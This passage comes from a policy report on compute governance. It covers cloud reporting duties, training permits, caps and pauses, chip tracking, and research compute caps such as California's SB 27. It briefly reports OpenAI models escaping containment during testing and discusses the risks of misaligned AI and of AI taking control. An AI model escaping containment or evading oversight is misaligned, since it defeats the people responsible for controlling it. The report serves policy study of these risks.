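*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) expanded the idea by proposing four roles for cloud companies: protecting AI systems and infrastructure, keeping records, verifying customers' activities, and acting against customers who break the rules. Record keeping is the simplest role to add to a reporting law. Enforcement is a much bigger step, because a private company would have to cut off its own customers on the state's behalf.

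Heim, Anderljung and colleagues explain in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that a cloud company can see how many chips a customer uses, of what type and when, and how much internet traffic goes through the cluster, all without reading the customer's data. Traffic helps distinguish training from serving a model to the public, because serving needs constant traffic whereas training typically uses data stored locally. It is probably a less reliable sign when a developer uses a model internally, for example to generate synthetic data, because this kind of inference involves little outside traffic.

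A cloud company can also use billing records to calculate the largest run a customer could have done. Even at an H100's full 8-bit speed, 10^26 operations take about 14 million chip-hours, so a customer that rented 10 million H100-hours cannot have reached the threshold with them. At 40% of 16-bit speed, the same run would take about 70 million chip-hours. But a bill for 70 million hours doesn't prove that the run took place, because the customer might have used them to serve a chatbot or train several smaller models. The company can therefore rule out a very large run more reliably than it can confirm one. If a customer divides its work among several providers, only an agency that receives all their reports can add up the total.

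Heim and colleagues would limit identity checks to customers who directly buy large amounts of AI compute, which would impose almost no privacy burden on consumers.

In January 2024, the US government proposed a narrower rule that would have required cloud companies to report whenever a foreign person tried to use US computing resources to train a large AI model, and to identify that person. The reports would not have covered American laboratories renting chips in the US. The Biden administration did not finish this rule either, and President Trump's regulatory freeze in January 2025 paused it pending review, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. US cloud companies therefore appear to have no general federal duty in 2026 to report their customers' training runs.

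Export law gives suppliers a more limited reason to question buyers. Under a policy announced in May 2025, a company may need a license to export advanced chips for training AI models if the end use or end user involves military intelligence, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. In March 2026, the Commerce Department withdrew its draft of a much broader rule, which would have required US approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The government would not learn from either policy what American developers train in the United States.

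### What advance notice is good for

A notice duty does not by itself allow officials to stop a run, so its value depends on what else they can do with the warning. The best use is probably to check the company's security. Someone can steal a model's parameters as soon as they exist, so a regulator that first asks about protection at release may be months too late. Commerce would have asked about security in its follow-up questions, while the company was still training the model or planning to.

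Notice also gives evaluators time to prepare. They need access to the model, suitable tests and people who understand the results, and a unit of 36 people has to choose which models to examine closely. If pre-training takes 70 days, notice at the start gives them ten weeks, plus however long post-training takes. They would still have to guess what the model will be able to do, since its compute gives only a rough indication.

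Lawmakers could also use several years of notices to check whether a threshold is out of date. The dispute between Sacks and Anthropic over 10^25 operations relied on outside estimates and one company's partial disclosure. An agency with a confidential register of runs could count how many models and companies each threshold would cover.

Advance notice is much less useful once something goes wrong. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the AI Act, complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post. If OpenAI had notified the Commission about both models before training them, officials would have known the models existed but would still have needed an incident report to learn about the break-in. At best, notice might have led them to ask how OpenAI planned to contain the models during testing.

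### Secrecy, leaks and cost

Developers have good reasons to keep their compute figures secret and even stronger reasons to protect their plans, since competitors could learn from a six-month plan what is coming and when. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that the information was extremely sensitive and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. The Defense Production Act would have prohibited disclosure unless the president determined that withholding the information was contrary to the national defense.

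Such a prohibition doesn't stop hackers, and the harm from a leak would depend on what the agency has collected. A developer might lose some commercial advantage if its compute figure leaked, but a leaked description of how it protects its parameters could help someone steal the model. Commerce planned to collect both from every company above its thresholds, so its files would have been an attractive target. A safer design would have developers file the compute figure and show their security arrangements to inspectors on site.

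Cost is a weak objection to requiring only notices. By Commerce's estimate, the reports would take a trivial share of a frontier developer's budget. American developers that sell in Europe already have to send the Commission a compute figure for each new model above 10^25 FLOP, so sending it to a US agency too would add little work. Most of the expense comes from what a notice can lead to, such as evaluations, stronger security and answering officials' questions.

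### Checking the figures

The harder problem is that developers report their own figures. A company slightly above a threshold can avoid its duties by reporting slightly less compute than it used, and the EU's 30% margin of error makes a small understatement difficult to prove.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor requested, recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their models and independent parties would check their safety claims. In a passage that ARI quotes, the report cites the tobacco industry as evidence that companies can distort public understanding even when contrary evidence is available. The comparison is more relevant to safety claims than to compute figures, which leave less room for interpretation.

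Regulators can check compute with fairly ordinary records. They could ask developers for both the parameter-based and the hardware-based figure, as Erben and colleagues propose. The two differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average, so an unexplained factor of three or four would justify further questions. Cloud bills could confirm the chip-hours behind the hardware-based figure, and electricity use provides a rough check for a developer with its own data center. At about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, 70 million chip-hours would consume about 88 gigawatt-hours before cooling.

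These checks would catch a large understatement more easily than a small one. They also wouldn't settle disputes about which operations belonged to the final model and which to discarded experiments, which matters because the rules exclude discarded experiments. Whistleblowers could help resolve these disputes, since employees know what each run was for.

Safety claims take more work to verify. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, examines how California can do this under SB 53. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives government bodies the job of verifying their claims. A year after it passed, Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to improve its ability to evaluate and assess those claims and ensure that the government receives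 enough information about serious incidents. Some of them have since joined organizations with a direct interest in the result: one now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another at Anthropic.

That conclusion is also a reason to add compute to the state's reports. California has to build expertise before it can judge whether a company has assessed catastrophic risk properly. It could check a compute total and the chip-hours behind it much sooner, and would then know whether a developer that filed no report on a model should have filed one.

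## Permits, caps and pauses for training runs

A reporting duty tells officials about a training run but leaves the developer free to carry it out. Four stronger controls restrict that freedom:

- A training permit is official approval that a developer must obtain before a large run begins.
- Conditions on a run are tests or security requirements that the developer must keep meeting for the run to continue.
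- A training cap is a limit on the compute that any one run may use.
- A pause is a halt to all runs above some amount of compute, until a set date or until certain conditions hold.

Neither the AI Act nor any of the three state laws includes permits, caps or pauses for training runs. New York's disclosure statement comes closest, but the developer only has to file it, and no official decides whether a run is safe enough to begin.

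### When evidence of danger is missing or disputed

The controls differ most when nobody knows whether a run is dangerous, which is usually the case. Suppose a developer plans a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody can test the model until training is under way. Halfway through, tests of the unfinished model suggest that it could help with cyberattacks, but the developer and the government's evaluators disagree about how much.

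| Control | Before the run, with no evidence either way | During the run, with disputed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | The run may start | The run continues |
| Permit | The run may not start until the regulator is satisfied | The run continues, unless the regulator can withdraw the permit |
| Conditions | The run may start | Whoever judges the tests decides |
| Cap at 10^26 FLOP | The run may not start at this size | The question does not arise |
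| Pause above 10^26 FLOP | The run may not start until the pause ends | A run already under way stops |

A cap applies regardless of the evidence about a particular model, so a developer with excellent reasons to think its model harmless would still have to train a smaller one. A pause at the same threshold has the same effect at first. Unlike a cap, it has terms for lifting it, and anyone who wants to resume training has to show that those terms have been met.

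The effect of permits and conditions depends heavily on who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two opposing views. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests persuasive enough to justify a pause, such as a randomized trial of whether a model helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed a global compute cap, would instead require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety.

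Neither kind of proof is easy to get. The UK's AI Security Institute has stated that evaluations cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe. A regulator that demanded such assurance today would have to refuse every applicant, which would amount to an undeclared pause. If it accepted much less, it would approve nearly all of them, because it could not tell safe runs from dangerous ones, and the permit would be a formality.

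### Permits tied to compute

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that governments build a permit system gradually from reporting duties like those in President Biden's executive order. Each duty would develop into something stricter:

1. Notice of a planned run would become a risk assessment before the run, and eventually official approval.
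2. Reports on security would become binding security standards.
3. Reports on large data centers would become regular usage reports, audits and perhaps inspections.
4. Sharing test results would become official approval before release.

The developer would first need a training permit. To get one, it would submit a safety case, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the capabilities it expects, its security and its testing plans. Belfield compares this to the approval regulators require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments. The run should not go ahead unless the regulator could be assured that the risks were low enough.

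Officials could judge the security part of such an application most confidently, because they would not have to forecast what the model will be able to do. The research organization RAND has defined five levels of protection for model parameters. When Belfield wrote, no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Requiring that level for a permit would therefore have blocked every frontier run of 2024, and officials would not have had to decide whether the models were dangerous.

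Belfield uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and expects governments to raise it so that it affects only a few systems. In Belfield's account, five to ten companies matter and each can do one or two frontier runs a year, so a permit office would receive five to 20 applications a year. It would probably receive more if the threshold stayed at 10^26 FLOP, since Kumar and Manning's median forecast is for 81 models above that level by the end of 2028.

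Permits would burden developers mostly by making them wait. Leaving a cluster of 100,000 H100s idle for a month while officials read the safety case would waste about $130 million at the rental price Heim and Koessler assumed. A developer could usually use the chips for other work in the meantime, but would still lose time to competitors in countries that don't require permits.

The case for these measures depends on bigger runs continuing to drive progress. Belfield acknowledges that it would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is evidence that algorithms have improved that much. Under a permit system with that threshold, Anthropic could have trained those models without a permit.

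### A treaty with power to interrupt training

Scholefield and colleagues prefer imposing conditions on developers to requiring prior approval. They propose a treaty that sets a compute threshold above which developers must undergo audits of their models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

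Such a treaty would stop fewer harmless runs than a permit system would, because training can proceed while evidence is being collected. But it would also stop dangerous runs later. By the time an audit finds something alarming, a partly trained model exists, and someone could steal it. The institutes might also disagree about the evidence, as the evaluators and the developer do in the example above, so the treaty would need a rule for whether training continues during a disagreement, and that rule could matter more than the compute threshold.

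### Where proposals for caps and pauses draw the line

International proposals tend to set much lower thresholds than laws do. Scholefield and colleagues list figures from 10^21 FLOP, proposed by Miotti and Wasil, to 10^25, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. Even GPT-3 used about 300 times the lowest figure. Some proposals set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10^23 FLOP, and would prohibit all runs above 2.5 × 10^25, including the laboratory's own. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has been free for anyone to download since 2024, was trained with more compute than that upper limit.

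Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, describe what governments would need in order to carry out a pause. Their "Compute Pause Button" would temporarily prevent any training run above a compute threshold, for example 10^25 FLOP at first. They choose compute as the trigger because tests for dangerous abilities can find only the dangers that someone has thought to test for.

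They do, however, want to use tests to update the threshold. When a model matches the previous best performance with less compute, an expert panel would lower the ceiling. If the ceiling were 10^25 FLOP and someone reached the same scores with half the compute, the panel might lower it to 5 × 10^24. This method's weakness is that the more efficient model already exists when the panel meets. Al Ramiah and colleagues would allow a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise, and the margin would also help with the delay.

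The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about advanced AI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, combine a cap, a permit and a ban on some research. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, has three tiers:

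- Above 10^24 FLOP, it prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need approval, and inspectors monitor the run and check that it uses only approved methods.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no approval.

The cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the states' threshold. At 2024 prices, a run at the cap of 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.3 million in computing, so the prohibition would affect many start-ups and some universities as well as the largest companies. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, at about 5 × 10^24, both exceed the cap. People could keep using existing models, so for some time the best models in use would be ones trained before the agreement.

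The halt would last until development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that this might require a research field with a years-long record of solving alignment problems (making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored development project. They accept that this could take decades. The agreement is therefore intended as a pause, but developers would experience it as a long-term cap.

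### The bills before Congress

Most US bills that would restrict frontier models apply after training. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would create a licensing system for advanced models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a developer would need approval before releasing a model, and independent organizations would do the testing. Because the permit would cover release rather than training, a company could train a model of any size and use it internally without approval, so the risks of theft, escape and internal misuse would remain.

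The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would intervene earlier. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before the companies used them internally or released them, and the commerce secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Testing before internal use is a significant extension, but it might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI's models escaped during the company's own testing.

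The bill would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or limit "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of those inputs, so CAISI could presumably use this power to cap training compute. Hashim and colleagues emphasize a different use, prohibiting fully automated AI research.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison of these two bills does not list compute as the test of scope. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) refers to frontier models without giving a number. Two other bills do use compute. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require government testing before release for any developer whose systems cross a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress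 would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The July version of the FRONTIER Act combined thresholds for compute, revenue and spending, and authorized a Commerce Department official to raise them by rule, according to a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). If thresholds should come down, as Anthropic argues, such an official might also need the power to lower them.

Several bills would let the government act in an emergency. A July bill would authorize the government to shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency power to halt dangerous models almost immediately, but most of its other provisions would take 18 months to start. A cap written into the statute could be out of date by then, so the power to set limits later is more useful.

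None of these bills is law. The package that California lawmakers introduced on December 7 includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). As described, the moratorium would apply based on what AI systems do rather than the size of a training run.

### Enforcing limits through the supply of chips

A government can punish a developer that exceeds a cap, but the developer may already have the model by then. Most proposals therefore also try to keep unapproved developers from getting enough chips. Belfield would let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Under an international agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries could import advanced chips only if they had a certified system for regulating frontier AI. Chips suit this approach even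 better than nuclear equipment in one respect, because many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, compared with six to 59 for each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls.

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it does | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict sales to certain buyers, places or uses | In force |
| Chip register | Gives each advanced chip an identity and records its owner | Proposed; not part of the AI Act or the three state laws |
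| Location check | Confirms where a chip is after its sale | Proposed; not part of the AI Act or the three state laws |
| Inspection of chips in use | Confirms that a data center is doing only permitted work | Proposed for caps; not part of the AI Act or the three state laws |
| Limit built into hardware | Prevents a chip or cluster from exceeding permitted use | Mostly designs |

Existing US export controls were not designed to cap training. Neither the May 2025 policy on military intelligence nor the worldwide permit rule that the Commerce Department withdrew would have limited what an American company trains at home on chips it already owns.

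Export controls also work poorly without records. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through the company Megaspeed, which Huang said he had not known about. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on whether he had really counted every chip Nvidia shipped to Megaspeed. With a register and regular audits, officials could have checked the count themselves.

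A register records where a chip should be, and a location check or an inspection shows whether it is there. Inspectors must then find out what the chip is doing. Belfield describes a method where an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an unreported run. This helps the auditor find hidden activity but doesn't reveal what the chip is computing, so officials would still need the operator's records to distinguish a prohibited training run from a busy chatbot.

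Hardware limits would prevent violations instead of detecting them. Al Ramiah and colleagues list four kinds: a ceiling on the operations a chip performs, a license it needs to keep working, a fixed set of chips it may connect to, and a lock on which models it can run. They concede that not all of the hardware modifications are ready for use. A ceiling on individual chips doesn't translate easily into a cap on training. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours, which a developer could divide among thousands of chips, each doing no more work than a chip that answers questions for the public. Restricting connections between chips addresses training more directly, because a large run needs many chips that exchange data quickly.

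The coalition that Scher and colleagues propose would find existing chips, track new ones, and give inspectors continuing physical access to the facilities that hold them, so it wouldn't rely on such hardware at first. It would prohibit clusters equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. At 40% of their 16-bit peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap, so the limit on clusters makes a secret run of that size impractical with current methods. The same chips would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for needing approval, in about 18 days, so the permit rule for runs below the cap would depend partly on developers' honesty.

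Developers could try to evade these controls by hiding chips, dividing work among sites, misreporting what a cluster is used for or moving to a country outside the agreement. Registers and inspections help detect concealment, but they can't stop a state from openly breaking its commitments.

### The argument for a cap

A cap attaches a severe consequence to a crude measure of risk, which is the reverse of what Heim and Koessler recommend, so its supporters need a different argument from the one that justifies a compute filter. The version given by Scher and colleagues depends on roughly six premises:

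1. Superintelligence built with anything like current methods has a substantial chance of causing human extinction.
2. Nobody can reliably predict how much training will produce a dangerous model.
3. Limits have to take effect before such a model exists.
4. Restricting compute and research keeps capabilities from advancing.
5. The United States and China can lead a coalition strong enough to bind everyone else.
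6. The danger that a halt prevents is worse than the costs it imposes.

The first premise rests on expert opinion. Many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. In a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task, which also implies that most did not give a chance that high. These figures are opinions, without the kind of failure data that supports estimates of nuclear or aviation risk. But the argument doesn't need exactly 10%, because even a 1% chance of extinction would be far higher than the risks societies accept elsewhere. The surveys don't measure how much a cap would lower the risk, which depends on the later premises.

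The second premise has good support, since compute predicts particular abilities poorly, but it doesn't show where to set a threshold. Proposed thresholds span a factor of 10,000 because nobody knows where the danger begins. Scher and colleagues choose a low one, reasoning that setting it too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would cost money and slow progress.

The third premise is why they would not wait for clearer evidence. Once a model exists that can cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments have to control how people run it, which is intrusive, as well as how they train its successors. The same reasoning could now weaken the case for their proposal. They wrote in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. A year later, AI systems do a growing share of the work on new algorithms,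 so a limit on training alone is probably less adequate than it was.

Some critics would rather build defenses and adapt, as societies do with most dangerous technologies. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies give attackers an advantage, possibly including biological weapons, which could be much cheaper to make than to protect everyone from. Even where defenders eventually gain the advantage, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have capable AI before every important system is secure. This is a good reason not to depend on defense alone, but defenses might still buy time at a lower cost than a halt.

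### Better algorithms under a cap

The technical objection to a compute cap is that developers can train more capable models without exceeding it. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP in a little over four years would match a run of 10^26 FLOP today.

Enforcement would weaken too. Work that now takes 16 H100s would take about five after one year, about two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would have to search for ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually for ordinary consumer computers, which Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two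 years of average progress.

The proposal would prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, but would exempt safe, specialized applications such as self-driving cars. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the prohibited research, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would also treat an unapproved method in a medium-sized run as evidence of prohibited research.

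The ban on research answers the objection in principle, but it makes the cap much harder to enforce, because officials can't trace ideas as they can trace chips. As AI systems do more of the research, the number of skilled people also becomes a worse measure of how much research is happening. The ban is therefore the least certain part of the plan. Without it, the cap delays dangerous capabilities by a few years at most, though even that could be worthwhile if governments used the time well.

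### Rivals who do not join

If only careful developers observe a cap, less careful ones could take the lead at the frontier. Scher and colleagues largely agree. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developers would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They conclude that the agreement has to be global, with the two governments offering other countries security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and pressuring reluctant ones with sanctions and export controls.

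They also thought in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to agree, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Industry opinion has moved since. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and co-founders, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This is less than asking for a halt, but the tools would include much of what a halt needs.

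The agreement would leave existing chips in place, so a country that openly broke it could complete a large training run quickly, leaving other countries little time to respond. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs 10^24 operations in about seven hours and 10^26 in about a month. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against dismantling them because they wanted people to be able to keep using current AI, and because a more permissive agreement seemed politically easier. They are optimistic that verification and a firm willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

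This optimism seems justified for small countries, which depend on imported chips, but much less so for the United States or China. If one of them withdrew, the other could impose sanctions or try to disrupt its program, and either step could start a wider conflict. The agreement would hold between them mainly if both believed that superintelligence would endanger them no matter who built it. A government that expected to control superintelligence and gain a decisive advantage from it would have a strong reason to cheat.

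### Concentrated power

Officials who approve training, track chips and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed agreement could help authoritarian governments, and its executive council would at first have only two members. Their safeguards include narrow legal authority, transparency and multilateral control. They also point out that the US government already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of some nuclear research.

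Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They argue that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, which could put one to ten people in control of the world's most powerful technology. This reply is strong for anyone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would see little to justify the new surveillance powers.

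A regulator that issues permits for training large models can concentrate power in established companies, whether or not it intends to, because they have the staff to write convincing safety cases. A cap sets the same limit for every company, and it would hurt those with the most chips more than their smaller competitors. But it would preserve the advantage of companies that already own models above the limit, unless governments regulated those models too.

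### Delayed benefits and the length of a halt

A cap would delay any benefits of more capable models, for example in medicine and science. Scher and colleagues list this among the drawbacks, along with losses to industry and financial markets and the end of the American lead. They argue that people could keep using current models and that specialized systems could still improve. That reduces the loss, but it doesn't help with problems that only more capable general models could solve.

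The size of the loss depends on how long the halt lasts. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. Supporters of a shorter pause hope that AI systems could soon do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt this because early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and building better ones would bring back the danger. The early systems might also be misaligned, and researchers would then have to get useful work out of systems they couldn't trust.

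The proposal's conditions for resuming raise a similar difficulty. It calls for a long record of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods will work on superintelligence. Under the agreement, researchers could do a great deal of useful work by studying existing models and training new ones with up to 10^24 FLOP. But they couldn't test their methods on systems much more capable than today's, so they would have to reach that consensus largely through theory and extrapolation. A government might never find that sufficient if it was cautious, or might declare the conditions met after a few years if it was impatient.

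## Limits on the compute spent on AI research

A cap on single training runs leaves much of an AI company's work unrestricted. Researchers run many smaller experiments to find the best data, architectures and training methods, and the usual rules for counting training compute exclude abandoned experiments. AI agents now do a growing share of this research. If they help find a training method that needs a third as many operations, the company can build a better model without a bigger run. McCandlish's disclosure suggests that Anthropic has been doing something like this. Several 2026 proposals would therefore limit a company's total research effort.

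Supporters call this approach "pacing". Eli Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) uses the term for any intervention that delays when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that has produced many of the detailed pacing proposals.

Two limits get the most attention. A research compute cap restricts the share of a developer's compute that may go to frontier AI research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. A deployment lag is a waiting period before a developer may use a new model to speed up its own AI research. During the wait, the developer can still sell the model, but its researchers must use older ones.

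### How a cap and a lag slow progress

Suppose a company needs eight months to develop its next model, and each new model doubles the speed at which the company works on the one after. With no limits, the first model takes eight months, the second four and the third two. Now suppose that a research compute cap makes the company a quarter slower throughout, or that a deployment lag keeps each model out of research for its first three months. The figures are invented, but they bring out the difference:

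| Model | No limit | Cap | Three-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Month 8 | Month 10.7 | Month 8 |
| Second | Month 12 | Month 16 | Month 13.5 |
| Fourth | Month 15 | Month 20 | Month 19 |
| Sixth | Month 15.8 | Month 21 | Month 21.5 |

The cap delays every model, starting with the first, because it takes chips away from research whether or not AI does any of the work. The lag doesn't delay the first model, but its effect builds up as AI takes over the research, and by the sixth model it has caused a longer delay than the cap. It also spreads out the later models. The sixth follows the fourth by about three weeks with no limit, a month under the cap and two and a half months under the lag. Longer gaps give evaluators more time to test one model before the next arrives.

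In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and his colleague Romeo Dean judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed. They think the choice is close enough that if one is much more feasible, advocates should push for that one. They also consider a freeze, under which researchers could not use any model above a set level of capability, however old it was. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger prefers blocking internal use to moving compute around.

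### Accounting for a whole company's compute

Lifland argues that checking a lag requires the same records as checking a cap, even though an inspector would seem to need only to find out which model the researchers use. An auditor has to account for all of a developer's compute, because a rule about research inputs has little effect if some of that compute is unmonitored.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a way to do this:

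1. The company logs every job its chips do. Each entry gives the GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), the type of chip, the time and the user. An entry for an experiment also identifies its code and datasets, and an entry for a chatbot's answers gives the model and the number of tokens. Records of AI agents point to the jobs that the agents started.
2. The company converts hours on different chips into a single unit, such as hours on an H100.
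3. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare machines.
4. The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its estimated error and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it classed as non-capabilities work.
5. An independent auditor checks the result.

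The conversion in the second step can change the answer a lot. Suppose a company does its research on 50,000 new chips and serves customers with 100,000 H100s. If it counts each new chip as two H100s, research uses 50% of its compute. If it counts each as three, research uses 60%. The company could honestly use either ratio, because a new chip may be twice as fast at one kind of work and three times as fast at another. This is why Dean and Larsen want the ratios published.

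Sorting the jobs is even harder. Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even when it also makes models safer. This broad definition makes the cap harder to undermine, but it also restricts some safety research. Research on getting models to follow instructions reliably, for instance, would probably improve both safety and the product, so it would have to compete for the capped compute. Dean and Larsen concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases.

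They also think that their basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under great pressure to report low figures. They estimate that with stronger auditing, the error could stay at about 6% even under that pressure. This figure is a forecast, not a result measured in an actual audit. If it means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for research could be using 26%, nearly a third more than it declared. The audit would still be accurate enough to distinguish a company that had cut its research sharply from one that had not.

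Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 already requires. They would then move it to financial filings or a dedicated law, where a false figure would bring real liability. They expect executives who had to vouch for the numbers to start checking them internally.

### Moving compute from research to customers

Their illustration of a paced company cuts capabilities work from 66% of compute to 20%:

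| Use of compute | No pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

AI research's share of the company's compute falls by 46 percentage points, of which 32 go to serving customers and 14 to safeguards and other research. The company would keep all its chips and could earn more from them in the short run, which makes this cut much easier to accept than an order to switch chips off.

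A percentage cap still lets research compute grow with the company's total compute, though. If that total grows 4.1-fold a year, the rate that Kumar and Manning projected for the world, a company cut from 66% to 20% is back to its old amount of research compute in about ten months. With a 15% cap, it takes just over a year. After that, research compute keeps growing as fast as it did before the cap, but it reaches each level later than it would have without one.

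In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use "intelligence explosion" to mean a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The simple arithmetic above matches their estimate, but it leaves out how much AI agents would have contributed in the meantime. They don't expect a year to be enough to prevent AI from taking control, and want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable, such as the international halt that MIRI proposes.

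An economic model gives some reason to doubt that cutting capability research is necessary. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers, while a regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety research early on lowers it to 51%. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same shift lowers it to 14%. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by less than one further percentage point.

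Gan would move compute from customers to safety, whereas Dean and Larsen would move it from research, mostly to customers. Both would increase safety work, but Gan's result depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger, which nobody has measured. The result is a good argument for considering a minimum share of compute for safety alongside a cap on research compute, but a weaker argument for having no cap.

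### What SB 27 would require

California's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would turn these ideas into law. State Senator Josh Becker introduced it on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised the Secure AI Project on it, give the most detailed account of its terms in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026).

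The limits apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Becker said the bill would cover the five fastest-moving laboratories but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

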